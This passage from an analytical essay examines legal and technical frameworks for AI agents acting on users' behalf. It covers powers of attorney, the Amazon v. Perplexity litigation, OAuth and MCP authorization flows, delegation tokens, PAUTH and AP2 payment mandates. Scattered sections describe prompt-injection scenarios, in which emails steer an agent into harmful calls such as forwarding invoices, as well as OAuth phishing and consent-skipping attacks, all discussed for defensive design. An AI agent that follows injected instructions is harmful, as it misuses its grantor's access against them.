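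Attribution can go too far by binding people to their software's mistakes. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two automated trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the trades were binding. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the software, which made sense because that software always did the same thing in the same circumstances. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody who builds or uses one has any particular hotel booking in mind. The 1999 Act lets individuals cancel some errors, but only their own slips while dealing with another party's program, so it doesn't help a traveller whose own agent books the wrong week.

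Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, suggest that courts judge AI systems by objective standards of reasonable behaviour rather than by intentions, and hold the people and companies that deploy them responsible. This seems workable for accidents, but it offers less guidance on how to split a loss between a traveller who gave a vague instruction and a company that built an agent too prone to guessing.

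### The provider as holder

The other reply is to appoint the company that runs the agent. The company is a legal person, it can carry insurance, and a court can order it to pay. Human investment managers already work this way, with authority over a client's account and duties that come with that authority.

The duty of loyalty would be the main obstacle to an AI agent's provider holding power of attorney for its customers. A holder must avoid conflicts of interest unless the grantor has agreed to them, and a provider might earn commission from hotels or sell advertising. The provider would also owe ordinary care across millions of errands that no employee saw. It could ask customers to waive most of these duties, but under the Uniform Act it would still have to act in good faith and would remain liable for its own dishonesty or reckless indifference. English law bars a provider from holding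 a lasting power unless it is a trust corporation. Providers have little reason to accept these duties while they can offer the agent as a tool and leave responsibility with the user.

The instrument theory is enough for a single trip, and it describes what courts are likely to do today. It fits poorly when an agent manages an old person's finances for years, because a tool has no duty to account to the family, and it is unclear whose instrument the agent is once its user can no longer direct it. In that case, it would be much safer for a person or company to hold the power of attorney, use the agent and answer for it.

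A service needs to know whom an agent acts for. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for delegation that a service can authenticate and an auditor can later check. They would extend the credentials already used for web logins to identify the agent as well as the user, and translate permissions written in ordinary language into firm access rules. This would give a court the chain of human and corporate names that the law requires, without making the agent a legal person.

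### Whether the service has to accept

A power of attorney is of little use if banks ignore it, and for years many did. The Uniform Act therefore gives a bank or other recipient seven business days to either accept a notarised power or ask for a certification, a translation or a lawyer's opinion. The recipient may not insist on its own form. If it refuses the power without good reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs. Some states apply these rules only to powers on the statutory form.

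There are exceptions for suspected abuse and for good-faith doubts about the power's validity. Another exception, which matters greatly for shopping agents, is that nobody has to accept a power if they would not have had to deal with the grantor in the same circumstances. A bank that holds the grantor's savings already owes the grantor that money, but an online shop has no obligation to sell to a would-be customer, so even a human holder with a perfect document could not force a sale. The Electronic Transactions Act does not help either, because it applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and a party that agrees once may decline the next time.

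Perplexity, an AI company, claimed a broader right when Amazon challenged its shopping agent. It accused Amazon of denying customers the right to have "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", Payments Dive reported. People do have that right, but it binds the person they hire and has never obliged every shop to serve that person.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in the user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents had no permission to use the store, and Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), it argued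 that trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful.

The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. Both concern unauthorised access to computers, so the court had to decide whose authorisation counts. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had not given it, whether or not the account holders had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) adds that she barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended the order about a week later, according to Bloomberg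 Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside after first considering who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the technical facts that the judges relied on. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers reply with instructions on where to go next, and the user's browser then contacts Amazon. On the record before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the judges held that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person gaining access was the user.

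This applies the instrument theory to anti-hacking law. If the customer is the one who enters the site, the customer may also be the one who breaks its rules. The judges worried that, on Amazon's reading, ordinary people could face criminal liability for using an AI browser. But a footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks where the ruling leaves those customers if Perplexity is not liable.

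The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. One harm Amazon claimed was that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, which Cooley describes as a comparatively abstract injury. But a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to the opinion as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The decision is narrow. It concerns two statutes and a preliminary order, and the court expressly declined to create a legal regime for agents. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn that the result could differ for an agent that runs on its provider's own servers and contacts the shop from there, as many agents do. Customers may be unable to tell the two designs apart, since the request and the parcel are the same, so the ruling gives a grantor no simple test of whether an agent is lawful.

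Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new complaint as resting on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a good deal, because the August ruling depended on a particular account of how data moved between machines. No court has yet given a final judgment on whether Perplexity broke the law.

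Amazon has not waited for one. The day before the new filing, it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent breached conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, Amazon specifically complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse uses these details from secure storage without being able to see them.

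### Who should control the account

The case for platform control is that the service bears the consequences of what agents do. Amazon argues that applications buying for customers should operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. This argument has some merit beyond commercial interest, because automated traffic adds load and can make fraud harder to spot, and a shop that must refund a mistaken order has reason to care who placed it. Goldman accepts that operators need the power to block hostile traffic but expects them to claim more power than they need. Civil-liberties groups made a related objection to the use of hacking law. According to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon's interpretation of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who collect information with automated tools.

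Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, try to separate the service's legitimate reasons from the others. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The holder can revoke this authority, and the proxy acts openly as the holder's representative. The right concerns only how someone uses an account, by hand or through software, and does not cover mass copying of data or getting round security checks.

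Their economic argument is about investment. A provider must spend money adapting its agent to a shop before it earns anything there. If the shop can shut the provider out afterwards, it can demand a share of the gains, which economists call hold-up. Zhang and Xu model it by dividing the gains according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join.

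In an invented example, automated shopping creates $12 of value, but the provider must first spend $5 adapting the agent. If the shop has a veto, all three parties must agree, so the customer, provider and shop would each receive $4. The provider would lose $1, so it doesn't invest, even though spending $5 would create $12 of value. If the shop has no veto, the customer and provider can create the $12 without its agreement and receive $6 each. The provider gains $1, so it invests.

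Without the veto, the provider has too little reason to spend on safety. If another $2 spent on safety would prevent $3 of harm to the shop and its other customers, the provider would keep the $2 because it does not bear that harm. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certified delegation, under which an agent that meets checkable standards for authorisation, auditing, data use and traffic gets protected access. The shop could refuse any other agent, but it could not refuse a certified one merely for being automated. Zhang and Xu's simulations support this arrangement for the values they chose, which they do not present as estimates of any real dispute.

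Under the proposal, Comet's refusal to identify itself would count against Perplexity, because an agent that hides what it is could hardly pass an audit requirement. Amazon also objects to Muse because agents bypass its personalised pages, but that would not be a safety reason to exclude them. Certification would also correct a bad incentive. At present, an agent that identifies itself is easy for the shop to block, whereas under certification it would gain access by identifying itself.

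Zhang and Xu limit the proxy to what the account holder's existing terms permit, and Amazon holds that its terms already forbid unauthorised agents. This is the scheme's weak point, because unless a law overrides such clauses, a shop could cancel the right by adding a sentence to its conditions of use. The scheme also needs a certifier that neither the shops nor the agents' makers control.

European banks already have to recognise one kind of delegated authority. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a bank must let a licensed payment company start payments from a customer's online account if the customer consents, even if the company has no contract with the bank. The company must identify itself to the bank each time. The bank may refuse it access only for objective, documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access, and must report the refusal to the regulator.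 The money in the account already belongs to the customer in every practical sense, so the law only had to settle how the customer may reach it. To give agents the same access to shops, a legislature would also have to require sellers to deal with customers they could otherwise turn away.

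## OAuth consent: what the "Allow" button records

Many mail, calendar and storage providers let outside software into their users' accounts, and most of them use OAuth to do it. This standard, whose version 2.0 dates from 2012, lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. In the mid-2000s, social networks often asked new members for their email passwords to search their address books for friends, which had the same drawbacks as giving a password to an agent.

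Most people know OAuth as a page with an application's name, a list of what it will be able to do, and a button labelled "Allow". Developers call this page the consent screen. *The Authorization Interface*, a guide for developers, explains that a provider typically needs one only for other companies' applications, since nobody expects Google to ask whether Gmail may see their Google account. By the same reasoning, a mail provider's own agent could read the mailbox without one.

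### From the button to the mailbox

For the $600 trip, the agent needs the invitation in the grantor's email. The agent's application is the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. The mail provider runs an authorisation server, which logs people in and issues tokens, and the mail service, which stores the messages.

1. The application opens the grantor's browser at the authorisation server. The link contains the application's identifier, the scope it is asking for ("read mail") and a return address. It also contains the fingerprint of a long random secret that the application has just generated. The provider now knows which application is asking, but not whose mailbox it wants.
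2. The grantor logs in on the provider's page. The provider now knows both parties. The application never receives the password.
3. The authorisation server displays the consent screen and the grantor presses "Allow". The provider records the choice. It has not seen what the grantor told the agent about the trip.
4. The provider sends the browser back to the return address with an authorisation code, a short-lived value that works only once. The application now knows that somebody agreed.
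5. The application sends the code and its secret straight to the authorisation server, which checks the secret against the fingerprint from the first step. If they match, the server returns an access token and often a refresh token. The application uses the refresh token only to get new access tokens when the old ones run out, and the grantor need not be there.
6. The application attaches the access token to a request for messages. The mail service checks that the token is valid and covers reading, then returns them. It knows which account and scope are involved but not what the messages are for.

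The secret protects the code on its way through the browser, where another program might intercept it. If the secret is v, the first link contains only c = SHA-256(v), which is easy to compute from v but practically impossible to reverse. A program that intercepts both c and the code still can't produce v. This technique, called PKCE, establishes that the program finishing the exchange is the one that began it, but not that the program is trustworthy.

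After the grantor clicks "Allow", the provider has the fullest record: the account, the application, the scope, the time of consent and usually a log of later requests. The application has the tokens and its conversation with the grantor. The grantor typically has an entry in a list of connected applications and no copy of the consent screen. OAuth's basic messages have no field for the task, and scopes are usually too coarse to single out one email. If the grantor clicks "Allow" so that an agent can read an invitation, the consent therefore records that the application may read the mailbox. If the agent goes on to read the grantor's medical letters, the provider's log will show a permitted application reading mail, just as it did for the invitation.

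The model should never hold the token. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other companies, makes this a firm requirement. The application adds the token after the model proposes a call. A malicious email then can't make the model reveal the token, but it can still make the model propose a harmful call, and the application will attach the token as usual.

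### What people understand of the screen

Researchers have mostly studied consent screens where people log in to one website with an account from another. *What Makes Users Refuse Web Single Sign-On?* (Sun et al., 2011) observed people using OpenID, an earlier login system with a similar redirect. It found that 71% of participants wrongly believed the website received their password, a mistake that makes people too suspicious of a legitimate ceremony. About half could not pick out a fake Google login page even when prompted, which leaves them vulnerable to phishing.

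Egelman (2013), in *My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!*, ran a laboratory experiment on Facebook's login. He varied how trustworthy the website was, how much profile data it requested and how the consent screen was laid out. These changes had no observable effect on whether people agreed, probably because they did not read the screen. Yet 88% broadly understood what data a site would collect, and 15% refused to use the login, citing privacy. Most participants therefore knew what such screens generally do but didn't notice differences between requests. That is a poor basis for approving agents, because it matters a great deal whether an agent can read mail or send it.

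Permission to act also seems harder to understand than permission to look. Robinson and Bonneau, who studied the same login system in *Clarity of Facebook Connect Login Permissions* (2014), found that people generally understood what a website could read from their profile but not everything it could post there. People expected different posting behaviour from different websites, although Facebook enforced the same permission for all of them. A grantor could easily make the same mistake with an AI travel agent by assuming that it will send only travel emails.

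Better information can change decisions. For *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information* (2023), researchers at Carleton University asked 200 participants to choose between login options, such as a password, Google or Facebook, before and after seeing which permissions each involved. Participants first chose mostly out of habit and convenience, but many switched to an option that released less data after seeing the comparison. The comparison probably helped because it offered alternatives, whereas an agent's consent screen usually offers only yes or no. The researchers had also asked participants to think about logins, which a traveller in a hurry would not be doing.

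A consent screen can mislead even a careful reader if it omits a fact they need to make the decision. In May 2017, many Gmail users received an invitation to open a shared document. The link led to Google's genuine consent screen, where an application calling itself "Google Docs" asked to manage their email and contacts. If a user allowed it, the application sent the same invitation to everyone in their address book. Google stopped the attack in about an hour and said that fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users were affected. The login page was real and the encryption was sound, as in Ellison's example of the bank, but a stranger had chosen the most prominent name on the screen.

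### How MCP uses the flow

MCP, the common standard through which agents reach their tools, builds on OAuth instead of defining its own system. In the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and sets out a procedure for servers that agents reach over the web. Programs that run on the grantor's own machine and exchange data with the agent directly should take their credentials from the machine's settings, so secrets may still sit in the kind of configuration files NIST's engineers warned about.

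An agent may not know in advance which authorisation server a tool uses, so its application first calls the mail provider's MCP server without a token. The MCP server rejects the call, and the application looks up the authorisation server and the scopes the call needs. The application then identifies itself, preferably by the address of a web document that gives its name and return addresses. The redirect, login, consent and exchange follow as before.

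Earlier versions of MCP relied on letting any program register on the spot. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains several login standards, criticised this for creating large numbers of anonymous applications. The July specification keeps it only for compatibility. The web document is better because it ties a name to an address, but this fails when an application's return address is "localhost", the name every computer uses for itself, because any program on the machine can claim that address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to display the return address clearly and recommends an extra warning for localhost. Ellison's objection still applies, since the grantor has to know which address to expect.

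The request must also name the MCP server that will receive the token. That server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the token it receives. A restaurant tool that obtains the agent's token for restaurant bookings therefore can't use it to open the mailbox. The application must also check the authorisation server's name when the response includes it. This check prevents a malicious server from getting the application to send it a code that a legitimate server issued, which is a danger for agents that connect to many servers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, lists the check among the changes in the July version.

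Remembered consent can give an attacker's agent access that the grantor never approved. Suppose a company's MCP server relays requests from many agents to a mail provider, which knows the relay under a single identifier. The grantor approves it once, for a travel agent. An attacker then registers a different agent with the relay and sends the grantor a link. The provider may skip the consent screen because the grantor has already approved the relay's identifier, in which case the attacker collects the authorization code. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires such a relay to get the grantor's consent for each newly registered agent before it contacts the provider.

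If an agent later needs more access, the server refuses the call and lists the missing scopes. The application sends the grantor through the flow again, and it has to ask for the old scopes together with the new ones to keep the access it still needs. As a result, the grant tends to grow. An agent that read mail in the first minute and has to send one message an hour later ends up with a token for both.

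Employees may not see a consent screen. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes an extension from June 2026 that lets an employer's login system grant access to every approved server. This makes sense when the mailbox belongs to the employer, because the employer is then the grantor. But it also removes a chance for the employee to notice what the agent can reach.

### Acting for someone and acting as someone

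*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, one party receives another's rights, within whatever limits the token sets, and the service can't tell the two apart. In delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity, and everyone can see that it represents someone else. Impersonation isn't necessarily dishonest, because the grantor may have agreed to it.

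The difference is visible in the token. This simplified one names only the grantor:

```json
{
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "sub": "traveller",
  "scope": "mail.send"
}
```

This one also names the agent:

```json
{
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "sub": "traveller",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-7" }
}
```

The "aud" field identifies the service the token is valid for, "sub" the person whose authority it carries, and "act" the party acting for that person. Suppose someone uses the token to email a hotel and accept a room at $340, and the grantor denies sending the message. If the token has no "act" field, an auditor can establish that the message was sent under the grantor's authority, but not whether the grantor, the agent or another program sent it. If "act" names travel-agent-7, the auditor can also establish that the authorisation server had recognised that agent as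 acting for the grantor, and can ask the agent's provider for its logs.

Neither token shows whether the grantor wanted the room, and the "act" field does not prove who used the token. If a thief copies a bearer token, the log will attribute the thief's messages to the agent. The evidence also comes from the authorisation server that issues the token, not from the grantor.

Real tokens often also have a "client_id" field, which identifies the application. Kasselman and colleagues use it to name the agent and put the grantor in "sub". This clearly improves on the first token, but a travel company could run a million customers' agents under one registration. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness's draft from April 2026, therefore proposes separate fields for the registered application, the person who gave the authority and the party using it. The draft leaves each organisation to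 decide who may act for whom.

Impersonation remains easier for developers. Under the token-exchange standard, a request that contains only the user's token can't produce a delegation token, because it doesn't identify who is acting. Even when the request identifies the agent, the authorisation server decides whether to include that identity in the token it issues. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. An auditor at most organisations would therefore have even less information than the second token provides.

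### A token that the grantor signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose having the grantor sign the delegation. They build on OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that handles logins such as "Log in with Google". Its provider issues an ID token, a signed statement of who has logged in. Their scheme uses this token and adds two others:

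- An agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe the system's abilities and limitations, for example that it can't process video.
- A delegation token authorises that agent to act for that person. It contains references to both identity tokens, such as their fingerprints, along with any limits on the task and the conditions under which it stays valid. The grantor signs it.

For the trip, the grantor would log in to the OpenID provider, register the agent and sign a delegation token with the dates and the $600 limit. Before accepting a booking, a hotel that received the token could check the signature, confirm that the two identity tokens are genuine, and see whether the booking falls within the limits. This addresses the problem of apparent authority in agency law, because the hotel would be able to read the limit. The token could also include an address where the hotel can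 record what the agent did, so that the agent's maker would not have the only log.

A hotel that knows the traveller's budget has less reason to offer a low price. South and colleagues suggest that verifiable credentials, an alternative format for signed statements, could help because the holder can disclose only some of their contents. The hotel might then see a limit for its own booking without learning the budget for the whole trip.

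The grantor's signature is better evidence than a provider's record of a click, because the provider can't produce it alone. But the scheme also relies on the signature to ensure that the grantor knowingly gave the authority, which a signature can't establish. If a phone signs whenever its owner taps "Allow", the owner can sign without reading the screen. If the agent's provider keeps the key, the signature adds little to the provider's own word. The proposal still needs a good consent step, though it would make that step much easier to prove.

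### Standards since the proposal

No standards body has adopted the three-token scheme as a whole. Work has moved towards combining existing parts of OAuth, much of it at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone can submit a draft there, and drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft by Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), came closest to changing the consent step. It added a field to the first request that identified the particular agent, so the authorisation server could ask the grantor about that agent instead of the application as a whole. The agent would then prove its identity when it exchanged the authorisation code for a token. The last version appeared in August 2025 and expired in February 2026.

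The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has gone further. By September 2026 an IETF working group on software identity had adopted it and replaced it with its own version, though adoption is only a step towards publication. The July version requires a unique identifier for every agent and prescribes the authorisation code flow when a person delegates authority. It also lists the minimum contents of a log, including the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. The list omits the task that the grantor gave the agent, which an investigator would need to tell whether the agent followed its instructions or exceeded them. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), another IETF draft from July, would combine OAuth with evidence of the user's consent, among other things.

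In a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South argues that OAuth works well when one organisation controls both the agent's access and the tools, and the user is present while the agent works. The paper recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. It also finds that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions, such as one in a team's chat channel.

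NIST is at an earlier stage. It took comments on its February paper until 2 April 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference announcement, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, summarises those comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites more. The centre plans a demonstration project but has not published a guide to building one.

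### Whether OAuth consent fits an agent

A photo-printing website is a typical OAuth application. The customer is present when the website asks for access, the website does the same thing with everybody's photos, and it fetches them directly from the service that stores them. An agent, by contrast, makes its choices after the person who granted access has left, nobody can list its actions in advance, and it may pass part of the task to another agent. If consent depends on the conditions that hold for the photo website, someone who presses "Allow" for an agent has consented to very little. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that frameworks designed for people at browsers need structural change before they can govern agents. Kasselman and colleagues think that existing standards, suitably combined, can meet most of the requirements.

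South and colleagues point out that OAuth's designers meant access to continue while the user was offline. But the photo website has nothing left to decide once the customer leaves, whereas an agent that finds a non-refundable $590 fare must decide whether to buy it. An OpenID standard called CIBA lets the grantor make such decisions while away. The agent's application contacts the authorisation server, which sends a prompt to the grantor's phone and issues a token only if the grantor approves. Kasselman and colleagues argue that a click in the agent's own window can't replace this, because the authorisation server must make the final decision. They concede that CIBA is poorly suited to confirmations in the middle of a task, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with the number of requests agents make. It seems useful for approving one expensive fare, but not for approving each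 of forty searches.

Ordinary applications can change too, even the day after the grantor approves them, but the developer decides what they do, and the provider can review or ban them. An agent's behaviour can also change because of an email that a stranger sends the grantor and that the agent reads. Extensions can narrow what the agent's token permits. Transaction tokens, which services use internally, go further by tying a token to one transaction, so a thief can't reuse it with a higher amount. None of this helps if the agent proposes the wrong transaction. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and expect a planning step to translate it into requests for access, but they leave the method outside the scope of their draft. The objection therefore stands on this point, because a grantor's wishes can constrain the agent only if somebody turns them into limits that a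 service can check.

The assumption of a single hop is easier to relax, at least in principle, because a token can list earlier agents by nesting one "act" field inside another. But Jones and colleagues allow the service to consider only the current agent in that list when it decides on access, so the list is more useful for auditing than for limiting what a chain of agents can do.

Some agents avoid the OAuth flow altogether. Perplexity's Comet shops on Amazon through a browser where the customer is already logged in. South warns that such agents bypass the controls that services build for outside software. No authorisation server shows a consent screen or issues a token that identifies the agent. Unless the agent identifies itself another way, the shop's log may show only a customer clicking through pages. No extension to OAuth can fix this while the agent doesn't need a token. Services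 could attract such agents with an OAuth route that works better than the website, but a shop that would rather keep agents out has little reason to build one.

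## Scope: what the agent may do

The scope of a grant is the set of operations it permits. Each operation consists of an action (such as reading, sending or paying), the object it acts on, and limits on amount, time and purpose. A request is within scope if it matches the action and object of at least one operation and stays within all of that operation's limits.

Suppose the hotel has written to ask when the traveller will arrive, and the agent has drafted a reply. Two different grants would let the agent send it:

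| Part of the scope | "Send mail" | "Send this reply to this hotel" |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send | Send |
| Object | Any message, to anyone | This text, to the hotel's address |
| Amount | No limit | One message |
| Time | Until the token expires | Until 6 p.m. today |
| Purpose | None | Confirm the arrival time |

The broad grant also covers an injected request to forward ten invoices. The provider can refuse that request under the narrow grant, because neither its text nor its address matches what the grant allows.

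Purpose is hard to enforce because a mail provider can't check it directly. Somebody has to translate it into objects, amounts and times, which can lose much of the meaning. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a grantor who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general, so the mail service could check the credential properly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

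Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this covers the whole path from approval to action: the controls must let through only operations that the grantor approved. If the controls block some approved operations, the agent can't do some of the work it was given. If they let through any unapproved operations, a hijacked agent can use them.

### Operators and operations

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says that OAuth usually breaks this condition. The paper calls a tool an operator, the details of a call its operands, and the two together an operation. In the operation "transfer $100 to Bob", "transfer" is the operator, and the amount and recipient are the operands. OAuth scopes attach to operators, so a bank that uses them can check only whether the agent may make transfers, however exact the grantor's instruction was.

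Sharma and colleagues give several reasons why finer scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", don't go far enough. The scopes multiply quickly, since 20 payees, 10 bands of amounts and 3 accounts make 600 combinations. A band also permits more than the grantor asked for, so an agent told to pay $100 under a $500 cap could pay $499. And some values aren't known when the grantor presses "Allow". For example, nobody can write "a quarter of my Citi balance" as a number until Citi reports the balance. This last objection is the most serious because it holds however many scopes a bank defines.

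A general cap is still useful. A company may want no agent to spend more than $500 at once, whatever the task. Sharma and colleagues call such standing rules "access control" and reserve "authorisation" for what an agent may do in a particular task.

### PAUTH: the task as the grant

An alternative, PAUTH (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), treats the written task as the grant. Each service works out which calls the task implies and lets only those through without asking. In the main example, the grantor wants the agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

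1. The grantor signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it. The agent's software sends the signed text to both banks, with descriptions of the available tools.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model has no access to web pages or emails, so nobody can plant instructions for it there. The bank never runs the program.
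3. Ordinary software at Chase cuts the program down to the parts that determine Chase's own call. The result is a natural-language slice, a formula for the call that Chase should expect. Here it is a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four, on condition that the balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record that ties the figure to the request that produced it.
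5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and compares the result with the request. They match, so Chase pays.
6. If the agent instead asks for $301, or names John as the recipient, Chase asks the grantor about that exact payment.

The envelope stops the agent from inventing a $4,000 balance to justify a $1,000 payment. Only the translation in step two relies on a language model.

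To test PAUTH, Sharma and colleagues extended AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for studying prompt injection. They used 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, and 634 calls that departed from the task by changing an amount or recipient, using an unneeded tool or skipping a condition. PAUTH let all 100 tasks through and blocked all 634 wrong calls. Translating a task cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents on average, depending on the model. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls, so one approval of the task's text could replace several approvals of individual calls.

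In these results, "blocked" means that the service asks the user, so safety still depends on the user's answer. The full score on the 100 tasks came after the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, 29 of the 100 also led to questions because they left something out, such as one that told the agent to update the rent payment without giving the new amount.

A valid signature on a value also doesn't guarantee that it is the value the grantor meant. In one of the test tasks, the user asks the agent to refund $10 "I just got from my friend". The bank's slice looks for a recent incoming payment of exactly $10 and permits a refund to whoever sent it, without checking who the friend is. If a stranger had also paid in $10, the refund could pass every check and still go to the stranger. The stranger would only be getting their own money back, but the friend would go unpaid.

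Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors are mostly harmless, since a wrong rule would rarely match a wrong call. This argument is convincing if the errors are independent. But if the agent and the bank use similar models, both may convert "next Friday" to the same wrong date, and the wrong call will match the wrong rule.

PAUTH also assumes that the user carefully reviews every task before submitting it, which is the kind of human step that Ellison wanted designers to analyse. Every service involved reads the task, so a hotel would learn the traveller's whole budget. South and colleagues hoped to solve this bargaining problem by disclosing only part of a signed statement.

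The scheme works much better when software can calculate the right choice, as with "Buy the cheapest item under $80". When a task calls for a model's judgement, PAUTH inserts a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the service asks the user. An agent could therefore book "the cheapest refundable room" without interruption, but not "a hotel I'd like". Many people want an assistant precisely so that they don't have to turn their preferences into exact criteria.

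### Structured requests in OAuth

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396) offers a more modest way to include details in an OAuth request. The application sends a list of structured entries instead of a single word such as "payments". Each entry's type determines which other fields it may contain. The standard's example requests a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A" and includes the account number. An authorisation server can show the grantor these details on the consent screen and enforce them afterwards.

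Sharma and colleagues object that the application must know every value when it asks for approval, so an agent with five payments to make needs five approvals. The objection is right for amounts the agent has yet to calculate, but it seems too harsh for limits. An airline could define a type with a maximum fare and a range of dates, and one approval would then cover any flight within those limits.

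A more immediate obstacle is that each service defines its own types. Zehavi (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the standard gives applications no way to look them up. Developers have to learn the fields beforehand, which is manageable for a shop that works with one bank but not for an agent that finds a new hotel website halfway through a task. Zehavi's draft would let applications retrieve a description of the types and receive a useful error message when a request is incomplete.

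### The trip as a signed mandate

Scopes that a computer can check are most developed in payments. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. In April 2026 the Alliance announced that its own specifications for agent payments would draw on AP2 and on a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

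The current version of AP2, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, records grants of authority in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers the money and is checked mainly by the credential provider, the company that supplies the card details. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, while a closed mandate covers one finished purchase.

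Suppose the grantor wants the flight and hotel booked by 6 p.m. UTC on 7 December 2026, for no more than $600 in total and $450 in any one payment. The $450 limit rules out the $590 fare that would leave $10 for the hotel. Using the fields in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a simplified open mandate would look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
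      "currency": "USD", "max": 45000 },
    { "type": "payment.budget",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 600.00 },
    { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
      "frequency": "ON_DEMAND", "max_occurrences": 2 },
    { "type": "example.merchant_category",
      "allowed": ["4511", "7011"] }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
  "exp": 1796666400
}
```

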